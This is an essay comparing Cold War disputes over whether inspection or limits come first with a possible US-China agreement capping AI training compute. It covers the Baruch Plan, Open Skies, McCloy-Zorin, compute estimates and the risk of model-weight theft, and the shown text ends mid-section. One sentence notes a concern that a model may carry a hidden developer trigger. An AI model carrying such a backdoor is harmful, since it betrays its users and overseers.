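# Verification First or Limits First: Which Order the Leading AI Power and Its Rivals Would Want

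## The Cold War dispute over order, and its counterpart in AI

An arms control agreement usually limits some weapon or activity and gives each side a way to check that the other complies. From 1946 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether the limits or the checks should come first. The United States took a verification-first position, meaning that inspection or monitoring had to work before any limit took effect. The Soviet Union took a limits-first position, meaning that the two sides had to agree on limits and begin to carry them out before inspectors came in.

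The United States and China would face the same choice if they negotiated over artificial intelligence. The United States is the leader in the technology under negotiation, as it was with the atomic bomb in 1946, and China is the laggard. One guess is that the Cold War pattern would repeat, with Washington asking for inspection first and Beijing for limits first. Their positions could also be reversed if the leader now has more to hide from inspectors than its rival does. If neither government wants limits at all, they would have no order to dispute.

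Order matters because a deal carried out in steps can stop halfway, and each side fears that it will stop right after that side has made its biggest concession. If a state scraps its weapons first, its rival may never admit inspectors. If it admits inspectors first, it may reveal its military sites and get no disarmament in return. Either can happen even if both sides were honest at the start, because governments change, legislatures refuse to ratify, and a crisis elsewhere can halt the talks after only one side has acted.

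### The proposals of June 1946

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs when the United Nations set up its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, presented the American proposal to the commission. He wanted an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material, and would inspect and license the rest.

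*The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of the speech, says that once a system of control was in "effective operation", with punishments fixed for violators, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones, and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy. Control would arrive "in successive stages", but Baruch gave no dates and left the Authority's charter to fix the stages or the means of moving from one to the next. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to compile complete information on the world's uranium and thorium, which would have meant surveying Soviet territory while the American bombs still existed.

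Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) based on atomic energy. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that evening that signatories would undertake never to use atomic weapons, to forbid making or keeping them, and to destroy all stocks within three months of signing. A committee would meanwhile consider how to police production, organise control and devise sanctions, but the scheme set no deadline for inspections to begin.

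*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the second proposal as reversing the order of the first. A year later the Soviet Union proposed an International Control Commission with extensive powers of inspection, but presented it as an addition to Gromyko's convention. *The politics of verification*, a chapter by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, takes this to mean that the Soviet Union still demanded that the weapons be eliminated before any control began. So by 1947 Moscow had accepted inspection on paper, but the timing was still in dispute.

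The two sides disagreed about more than timing. Nogee (1960), in *The diplomacy of disarmament*, points out that Baruch asked for international ownership of atomic plants, while the Soviet Union would accept, at most, inspection of plants it owned itself. Gromyko also objected that his country could not count on the goodwill of the majority on the control body, and Baruch insisted that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Nogee judges that the Soviet Union mainly feared the plan would preserve the American monopoly. A better sequence of stages would have partly met that fear but left the hostile majority in place.

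### Inspection as espionage

*The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), written at the RAND Corporation, found that from 1946 to 1970 American negotiators always insisted on some form of on-site inspection, meaning visits by foreign or international inspectors to the sites of the activity being limited. Soviet negotiators "usually but not invariably" answered that any inspection before general and complete disarmament was just an excuse for espionage.

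The charge had some basis, because the information that shows whether a state is keeping an agreement is often the same information an enemy would need to attack it. SIPRI's example is the Open Skies proposal of 1955, in which President Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over their territory. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights would have eased that fear. But the United States also had the weapons for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The main thing its air force lacked was accurate information on where the targets were, which the flights would also have provided, whatever Eisenhower intended.

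The best-known statement of the Soviet view comes from the nuclear test ban talks of the late 1950s. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet ambassador, compared the Western delegates to hunters arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The hunters would debate refrigerators and trunks, then brands of mothballs, and finally quarrel while the bear walked about unharmed.

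SIPRI considers the comparison from both sides. An American could reply that there is no point in shooting the bear if nobody knows how to keep the skin from rotting. A Soviet delegate could answer that once the bear is dead, both hunters have every reason to look after the skin, so agreement on the goal makes the details easier. The comparison seems flawed because a spoiled skin hurts both hunters equally, whereas a disarmament agreement that fails for lack of inspection hurts the side that complied and benefits the side that cheated. The complying side therefore has a reason to argue about mothballs in advance. But Tsarapkin was right that such arguments have no natural end, and a government that doesn't want to disarm can use them to delay indefinitely.

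In 1956 France proposed a compromise that ruled out control without disarmament and disarmament without control, and called for as much disarmament at each point as the parties could then control. Nogee concludes that this formula addressed the problem in principle but that nobody could work it out in practice.

### McCloy and Zorin, 1961

By 1961 both governments said they wanted general and complete disarmament, and the argument had narrowed to a more technical point, the order of disarmament and verification, which is also the point that matters most for AI. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, negotiated a statement of principles that year with Valerian Zorin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. Under the American draft, which the State Department sent to embassies in *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, disarmament could move from one stage to the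 next only after the parties had verified the stage before. Zorin replied that Moscow feared a switch from full disarmament to isolated measures involving "control over armaments", according to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*.

In September the Soviet side accepted an American text except for one sentence, which concerned what inspectors could look at. If two states agree to cut their missiles to a fixed number, inspectors can verify the cut by watching each state destroy its surplus. To know that neither has more than the fixed number left, somebody also has to count the remaining missiles and look for hidden ones. McCloy wanted both kinds of checking, and Zorin would accept only the first.

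In a secret cable of 18 September, *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised Washington to drop the sentence and sign. They reasoned that if the United States refused after getting nearly everything else, it would seem to want a pretext to avoid agreement. McCloy would state the American position in a separate letter to Zorin to make clear that it had not changed. The *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961) came out two days later. It contains much of what the United States had wanted: disarmament in stages, verification of each stage before the next, and inspectors with unrestricted access and no veto. But it ties the extent of control to the disarmament measures under way in each stage, and does not provide for verifying the forces that a state keeps.

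McCloy's letter, of the same date, said that inspectors must also make sure that retained forces "do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". Zorin replied that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". He explained why at the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) that November, arguing that inspecting the weapons states kept would give a one-sided advantage to any state with aggressive intentions and would amount to "a legalized espionage system". He objected in particular to the first stage of the new American plan, which would cut each side's forces to 2.1 million men and open everything that remained to inspection, including the atomic industry and the means of delivering nuclear weapons. He thought this required an enormous amount of inspection for little disarmament. In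 1962 the two governments presented full draft treaties in Geneva that contained the same disagreement.

Both men had a point, and better drafting probably wouldn't have helped. A ceiling does little to limit weapons if nobody checks it against total holdings, but a full inventory of a rival's remaining weapons is very good intelligence. By this time Moscow had moved some way from Gromyko's strict sequence (Zorin said he wanted international control from the beginning), so the dispute was about how much inspection a given amount of disarmament would justify.

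### Compute, and what the two sides would bargain over

In AI, the obvious thing to bargain over is compute, meaning the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. In training, the chips produce a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training limit is an agreed restriction on building AI models, and its simplest form is a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use in one training run.

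The size of a run is the number of arithmetical operations that go into it, and this depends on four quantities:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 10,000 chips that are each capable of 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A foreign government that knows how many chips a state has and how fast they are can use the same arithmetic to calculate the largest run the state could have completed in a given period, even if it knows nothing about the software.

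Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start from chips and data centers, mainly because these are easier to monitor than weights and code, which anyone with access can copy onto a drive without leaving much trace. Few factories can make the chips, and a large data center is a big building with a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. A state can spot one with its own remote monitoring, such as satellites, which arms controllers call national technical means. However, a rival needs the owner's cooperation to learn how many chips are inside and what they are doing, because satellites can't show either.

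Compute transparency, the general name for that cooperation, means letting another party learn how many AI chips a state has, where they are, or what it uses them for. The national total is a statistic that outsiders can already estimate to some extent from trade data. A list of locations could be used to target sabotage or missile strikes. Information about use is the most sensitive, since the same chips that train a new model also serve ordinary customers and may do military work. An inspector who can tell these uses apart has probably seen something the owner would rather keep private.

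The focus on AI hardware has a precedent in the 1946 American report on which Baruch based his plan. The report concentrated on uranium because, as the historian Alex Wellerstein puts it in a remark that Summerscales quotes, no amount of knowledge could make a bomb without it. The idea lost its appeal by the 1950s, when uranium ore turned out to be more abundant than people had thought. Chips are scarce enough to count for now, but focusing on them could also lose its appeal if many more countries learn to make good ones, or if better methods let developers build dangerous models with far less compute.

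For AI, verification-first would mean that the United States and China open their chip counts or data centers to each other, confirm that the monitoring works, and only then begin to observe a ceiling on training. Limits-first would mean that they agree on a ceiling and start to observe it before bringing in monitors. As in 1946, there is a fear that the process will stop halfway, but the consequences look a bit different. If the deal collapses, a government that held back its training runs can start them again, though it won't recover the lost months, while one that disclosed where its data centers are can't take the disclosure back, and moving a data center is very expensive.

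The closest precedent is probably the exchange of 1961, not that of 1946. In 1946 Gromyko proposed destroying every bomb, whereas a training limit would destroy nothing. Both states would keep their chips and use them for anything the agreement allows, so verifying the limit would mean checking what each side retains. If either government took Zorin's 1961 position that inspectors may watch what a state gives up but not look at what it keeps, inspectors would have almost nothing to inspect.

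### Who leads in December 2026, and by how much

The United States leads China on every measure that bears on such a negotiation. The size of the lead varies a lot.

Judged by the performance of public models, the US lead over China is a matter of months. Researchers usually take the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and measure how long ago the best closed models reached the same score. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this lag roughly measures the gap between the two countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on 3 December for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own capabilities index and found a similar average lag of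 four months in early 2026.

These numbers change with release dates. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That was above several leading American models, which scored 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi trailed the top closed models on the same index by 11 to 12 points. American companies had released new models in the meantime, turning near-parity in late October into a clear American lead six weeks later.

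The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, the three-month figure may somewhat understate China's lag. But the figure also leaves out any stronger model that a Chinese company has kept closed, which may make the lag look longer than it is. None of these comparisons covers models that laboratories in either country have built but not released.

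The lead is longer in cyber capability, the skill of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and found that the best open-weight one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in late October. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei has a commercial stake in the answer, but Epoch's measurement falls at the low end of his range. Models six months behind are still quite capable. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built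 working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

The gap is widest in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. They also report that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. A factor of seven is a little under three doublings, so at that pace China is something like two years behind the United States in compute. This estimate is crude because it assumes that Chinese capacity grows as fast as the world's. The percentages are also based on where the chips are located, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

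Chip quality is harder to put into one number. The United States also leads in quality, and it tries to stay ahead through export controls that keep the most capable American-designed chips out of China. Huawei and other Chinese firms design their own chips, but controls on chipmaking machines have held back the factories that produce them. The seven-to-one ratio already reflects part of this disadvantage, since a faster chip adds more computing capacity. Quality would still matter separately in a negotiation, because an agreement that counted chips regardless of speed would favor the United States far more than one that counted operations.

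By these measures, China is about three months behind the United States on public models, six or seven months behind on cyber, and perhaps two years behind on compute. It isn't obvious how China stays within months of the leader with a seventh of the compute. Efficient engineering probably explains some of it, and learning from the outputs of American models or renting chips abroad might too. China may not stay this close if its compute shortage takes a few years to affect its models. For a negotiation about training limits, the compute figure is likely the most relevant, because the two governments would have to count compute and a ceiling would restrict it. Still, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether China has almost caught up, if Chinese officials look at model scores and American officials look at data centers.

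## The case that the old pattern repeats

A country that leads in a technology loses little by waiting. While negotiators design and test an inspection system, the leader keeps using its advantage and often adds to it. The country behind has less to bargain with. The leader doesn't know exactly how much of the technology its rival has, where it is kept or how fast the rival is catching up, and this uncertainty gives the rival some protection against attack, sabotage and economic pressure. Inspection removes that protection at the start, while the limit meant to compensate for this comes later or never.

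A leader therefore has reason to ask for verification first, and a laggard has reason to ask for limits first. Baruch openly made the leader's case in 1946, when he told the commission in *The Baruch Plan* that a country must have "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up "winning weapons". This reasoning does not depend on uranium or communism, so if it is right, it should also apply to chips.

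The argument depends on the leader keeping its advantage during the early stages and on the laggard's secrets being worth something to an adversary. Nuclear history has a good example of each.

### The American monopoly in the early stages

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the history of the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They describe the plan's opening survey of Soviet uranium as a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have withdrawn partway through and kept what it had learned.

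Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same complaint in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet he said it was asking the Soviet Union to disclose both pieces of information before the Americans decided whether to keep negotiating.

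The United States could have kept making bombs in the meantime. The covering letter to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American study behind Baruch's plan, is reproduced by the Nuclear Museum. According to the letter, the plan did not require the United States to stop production when it proposed the scheme, or even when the scheme began. How long to continue was a matter of "high policy" to be decided later. *Pravda*, in its first detailed attack on Baruch, asked why the Americans could go on producing bombs through most of the process.

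Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. If the early stages had taken two years, the American arsenal could have grown sevenfold without anyone breaking the agreement, while inspectors were still mapping Soviet ore.

The survey would have been valuable to Washington. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. He usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked good ore. He could have learned from a survey whether he was right. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop a Soviet bomb, but planners struggled to choose targets because they had so little intelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore count a preventive attack among the risks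 of inspection for Moscow.

Some American officials considered stopping bomb production at once. Richard Tolman, a physicist advising Baruch's team, analysed the idea in a classified memorandum of October 1946. *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) recounts his warning that a well-publicised halt followed by a decision to resume would have "a serious adverse effect on international relations". A leading power that stops first may therefore find it awkward to start again, because a restart can look like a threat even if the other side caused the breakdown. A government that announced a pause in AI training and then ended it would probably face the same problem.

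Secrecy also affected how Washington judged the risk of waiting. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Groves used his control of classified information to impose his own view of how long the monopoly would last. Secrecy rules kept scientists who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, among them Vannevar Bush and James Conant, from arguing their case properly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A government has time to spend several years building an inspection system if it believes it is twenty years ahead, but it should move faster if it believes it is three years ahead. American officials today could also overestimate how much time they have if they looked only at their lead in data centers and ignored how close Chinese models are to American ones.

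### Open Skies and the value of a target list

Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955 included inspection but no limits, so it was an almost pure case of verification-first. The terms were the same for both sides, but the American government did not expect equal benefits. The day before Eisenhower made the offer, Secretary of State Dulles drafted a top-secret message to Washington, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, reporting that military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets". Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic.

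The reason was that the air force was short of target data. According to SIPRI, the shortage was so bad that "creative guesswork" helped lengthen its list of Soviet targets. Soviet planners presumably had fewer gaps in their data, because the United States had a free press and public maps.

The air force was already trying to get such photographs without Soviet permission. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period records that on 28 June 1955, about three weeks before the offer, the department received a request to cooperate in Genetrix, an operation to send reconnaissance balloons over the Soviet bloc. A year later the U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union and immediately became the most important source of intelligence on it. Eisenhower was asking Moscow to hand over information that his own government would take considerable risks to get.

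Khrushchev gave his answer within hours, at the conference buffet. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded him as telling Eisenhower that the flights would merely let both intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. Khrushchev said the flights would leave armaments at their current level, or even let them grow, and that the right way to begin was to reduce armaments. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides.

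They were all describing the same photographs. The Americans would keep these whether or not peace lasted, but their power to reassure anybody would depend on its lasting. SIPRI concludes that the arrangement could have been dangerous to the weaker party in a hostile atmosphere with a clear imbalance of forces.

### An example with invented numbers

We can work through the same logic for AI with invented numbers. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute available for training and the laggard has 3. They discuss an equal ceiling, under which neither may use more than 4 units for training. Both would keep their chips, so the leader would have to leave 6 units idle or use them for something else. The first step takes a year, neither side adds any chips, and then the talks collapse.

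| | Verification comes first | The ceiling comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the leader trained on that year | 10 | 4 |
| Compute the laggard trained on that year | 3 | 3 |
| Leader's advantage in that year's training | 7 | 1 |
| Chips each side holds after the collapse | 10 and 3 | 10 and 3 |
| What the leader knows about the laggard | How many chips it has, and where | Only its own estimates |
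| What the laggard knows about the leader | How many chips it has, and where | Only its own estimates |

If verification comes first, the leader trains at full speed all year and ends up with a list of the laggard's data centers. It can use the list to tighten export controls, trace smuggled chips or, in a crisis, choose targets. The laggard gets a list too, but this argument assumes the laggard can do less with its list, because it does not control the leader's chip supply and is weaker in other ways. The leader also has not restrained itself in return.

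If the ceiling comes first, the leader gives up 6 units of training for a year. The laggard loses nothing, because it never had more than 4 units, and it keeps its secrets.

The leader also has much more to lose than the laggard if the other side cheats on a ceiling that has no inspectors. If the leader secretly trains on all 10 of its units, the laggard is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement. But if the laggard has 3 extra units that nobody knows about, it can train on 6 while the leader keeps its word and trains on 4, and the leader loses its lead without noticing. The leader therefore has a good reason to insist on inspection even if it has no interest in espionage.

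Growth in chip stocks over the year weakens this argument. If both stocks in the example doubled every nine months, the pace that Epoch AI reports for new capacity worldwide, the laggard would reach 4 units in under four months. The ceiling would then constrain it too, and it would start to want proof that the leader was complying. Without an agreement, the laggard would have about 7.5 units by the end of the year and the leader 25. So a laggard can be relaxed about verification only while the ceiling is above what it could build. If Beijing asked for limits first, it would presumably want a ceiling that left it plenty of room to grow.

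### An equal ceiling and a freeze

A freeze, which holds each side at its current level, changes the laggard's position completely. In the example, the leader stays at 10 units and the laggard at 3, and neither side leaves any chips idle. The leader gives up future growth, but the agreement preserves its 7-unit advantage.

The laggard has reason to refuse this limit whether it comes before or after inspection. Imposing it earlier would only lock in the laggard's inferiority sooner. Cutting both sides by the same percentage would also keep the laggard behind, since a 60 percent cut would leave the leader with 4 units and the laggard with 1.2. A laggard wants to start with a limit that constrains the leader more than itself, so "limits-first" is a slightly misleading name for its preference.

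The leader would still want inspectors under a freeze, because the laggard would have a strong incentive to build a fourth unit in secret. But it could more easily accept a limit that started before they arrived, since it would be giving up growth rather than existing capacity.

A similar dispute came up repeatedly in the 1940s. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, argues that Stalin would never have accepted a plan that might have locked in the American advantage, even for a short time. In November 1948 the Soviet government drafted instructions for its delegates on proposed quotas for atomic production. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet position was that quotas were of no use unless states also prohibited atomic weapons. A quota would have regulated future production without affecting the bombs the United States already had.

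Researchers have already applied this point to AI. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works.

A laggard might still accept a freeze if it expected to fall further behind, since being held at 3 against 10 is better than drifting to 5 against 25. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the American disarmament agency, set out a similar hypothesis that Soviet interest in serious limits would be high when, among other things, Soviet leaders saw no breakthrough coming in their favour, accepted Western superiority as permanent and found the cost of arms excessive. They deliberately did not endorse it because they thought the evidence on Soviet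 motives was too thin. The hypothesis is still useful for thinking about China. If officials in Beijing came to believe that export controls would keep widening the gap in compute, a freeze might start to look tolerable. They would have less reason to accept one if they expected Chinese factories to close the gap within a few years, because the freeze would stop them from catching up.

### What this predicts for Washington and Beijing

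On this view, Washington would ask for chip counts, data center locations and a proven monitoring system before it held back any training run. Like Eisenhower, it would present these demands as reciprocal. If it offered an early limit at all, it would prefer one set at current levels.

Beijing would ask for a common ceiling that took effect on signing, low enough to restrain American companies but high enough to leave Chinese ones room to grow. Monitoring would come later and cover only what the ceiling required. Beijing would reject a freeze as a way to make the American lead permanent, and would object that a chip census mainly helps the United States enforce its export controls. It might well demand an end to those controls as part of the first step, since they help the United States stay ahead.

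If rank drives the dispute over order, the dispute should be sharper where the gap between the powers is wider. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier to find in 1946 if the two powers had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, because they could then have agreed on symmetrical terms. Similarly, Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. China is far behind in compute but only months behind in public models, so by this reasoning the dispute should be sharp in talks about chips and milder in talks about, say, testing finished models for dangerous abilities.

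Two of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear technology and AI would probably make the dispute worse. First, they think nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI activity. If verification takes longer to build for AI, the leader keeps its advantage for longer while everyone waits. Second, they see no obvious plateau in the strategic value of AI. A nuclear power gains little from more warheads once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack, but an AI leader may never feel that it has enough to stop safely.

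They also warn that the early nuclear period is a single case, and that their account relies mostly on American sources because historians have written less about the Soviet side. That is weak evidence for a general rule about leaders and laggards. The prediction can at least be tested, since it would clearly be wrong if Beijing offered to open its data centers before any limit existed, or if Washington idled chips on the basis of a promise alone.

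### Offers made to be refused

Much of this evidence consists of formal proposals, and governments often make proposals that they expect the other side to reject. SIPRI reports that one historian calls this "onus-shifting". Its clearest example comes from the arms talks that began in 1969. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wrote that Nixon must have known Moscow was very unlikely to accept.

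Open Skies looks suspicious for the same reason. Dulles hoped it would deprive the Soviet Union of the propaganda advantage of its slogan "ban the bomb". According to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would never agree, but thought a refusal would make them look like the main obstacle to arms control.

The offers of 1946 were not much better. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the people who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed in it. They are less sure about Truman, and they think Baruch was weakly committed at best. Baruch and his associates regarded their plan as the most the United States could offer, and would rather have no deal, and decades of American dominance, than compromise. Williams quotes Baruch saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude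 that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

The Soviet side was no more sincere. Historians believe it did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's plan, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 Molotov, his foreign minister, suggested adding international control to the Soviet position because the Americans were attacking it for leaving control out, and Stalin approved. From the Wilson Center's description of their cables, the two men seem to have been trying to fix a weak argument. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

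Bloomfield and colleagues warned against inferring Soviet interests from Soviet speeches, which they compared to working out an elephant's shape from its trunk. That seems right, so the proposals of 1946 and 1955 are not proof that either government wanted an agreement.

The objection is weaker against the claim about order. A government that makes an offer for show still runs some risk that its rival will accept, so it has reason to propose terms it could live with. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Khrushchev remarked, in Eisenhower's presence, that people at conferences always made proposals knowing others would reject them. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." He could say this because his military advisers had told him the United States would come out ahead. Dulles's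 cable is better evidence of this than a speech would be, since he was writing in secret to his own department.

Sincere and insincere governments would also make the same opening demands. A leader that wants the talks to fail can demand the laggard's secrets at the start, because the laggard will almost certainly refuse. A leader that wants the talks to succeed but fears being cheated will make the same demand. A laggard, likewise, may insist on limits before inspection whether or not it wants a deal. The historical pattern is therefore a fair guide to Washington's and Beijing's opening positions, but it doesn't reliably predict whether either would sign if the other accepted.

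## The case that the positions invert because the leader has more to hide

Eisenhower could offer Open Skies in 1955 because his advisers expected the United States to learn more from the flights than it gave away. Advisers to an American president who proposed opening AI laboratories to Chinese inspectors would probably expect the United States to give away more than it learned. The most valuable things in those laboratories are computer files, and China, which would be sending the inspectors, would have the most to gain from copying them.

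If that is right, the United States would resist the kind of inspection it used to demand, and China might start asking for it. The positions would invert completely only if the United States preferred limits with little inspection to limits with a lot, and China expected to learn more from inspections than it revealed.

### What a visitor could take from a laboratory

A Soviet inspector who toured an American bomb plant in 1950 could have learned a good deal, but could not have taken a bomb home. Getting the material for a bomb was also a bigger obstacle than knowing how to build one. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still took four years to test its copy, largely because it first had to find uranium and build reactors.

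A trained AI model is different because the weights are the finished product. Producing them may take thousands of chips running for months, but a rival who copies them can run the model on its own chips without repeating the training.

A rival that stole a model would still need chips to run it, and China is short of chips, so the model would do more for a small group of demanding users, such as a military hacking unit, than for the whole economy. Stolen weights also go out of date. If China is about three months behind on public models, a copy of the best American model would close that gap at once, but the gap would start to reopen with the next American release. Training methods stay useful for longer, because a laboratory that learns how a competitor prepares its data, or which of its experiments failed, can use that knowledge in every model it builds afterwards. Inspectors who had no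 access to the weights could therefore still do lasting damage by reading documents and talking to staff.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission on China that Beijing's reasons for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. The leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Anthropic had not put its Mythos model on general sale, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also held a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which a foreign intelligence service could use straight away.

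Lohn also thinks know-how is becoming easier to steal. Stolen blueprints for an advanced chipmaking machine are of little use without engineers who have decades of experience keeping one running. Companies are now writing down that kind of experience for AI agents to use, and a thief can copy what they write.

Chinese developers already learn something from American models as ordinary customers, through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, an advocacy paper, repeats Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges of this kind through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But the copies are less capable than the originals, according to a White House memorandum described in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If so,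 the weights and methods inside the laboratories are still worth much more to a Chinese developer than anything it can get outside them.

It is less clear how badly Beijing wants them. Lohn argues that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, whatever they cost, while Chinese companies are racing to spread cheap models that are good enough. Beijing blocks American AI services and worries that a foreign model might carry a hidden trigger from its developer, a concern that would also apply to a stolen model. Lohn concludes that China's incentives are mixed, although it is certainly taking steps to acquire the technology.

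The American negotiating position depends on what American officials believe about China's motives, and many of them assume the worst. McGuire, who ran US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees even a dialogue on AI safety as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. Officials who suspect China would use talks this way are unlikely to welcome inspectors.

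### What Chinese developers have left to hide

American inspectors would find less worth taking in return. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' source code and weights. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Moonshot's July release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). An inspector would gain little by secretly copying the model from Moonshot's servers, because anyone can download it.

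A company that publishes its models' weights still has secrets, such as its training data, its methods and any model it has not released. Chinese companies are also publishing less of their best work. Alibaba withheld the weights of a major model for the first time in September 2025, with Qwen3-Max. The newsletter AI Central reported the following April that Alibaba had kept every leading model closed since then, while promising to go on publishing smaller ones. ChinaTalk, in *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, describes a wider move in the same direction and doubts that the state would pay the billions needed to keep the best models open.

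The government may push the same way. From June 2026, Chinese officials held closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* says China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, however, laboratory leaders reported no such pressure.

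So the argument from Chinese openness may not hold for long. The argument from rank is stronger, because a leader gains little by copying a weaker model, whether or not that model is public. Efficiency is the exception, because American companies would probably like to know how Chinese laboratories stay so close with so much less compute.

China's more sensitive secrets concern hardware. Practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Training the best Chinese models, they said, still relied largely on foreign chips that companies use through partners abroad. A full account of China's chips would show Washington who those partners are. Broadly, then, the United States has more to hide when inspectors look at software, and China has more to hide when they look at hardware.

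### How much inspection an agreement can bear

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the inspections that would show whether a state is keeping its word would also show its rival how to fight or outbuild it. This prevents agreement even though both sides could save a great deal of money by agreeing on the outcome of an arms race instead of competing.

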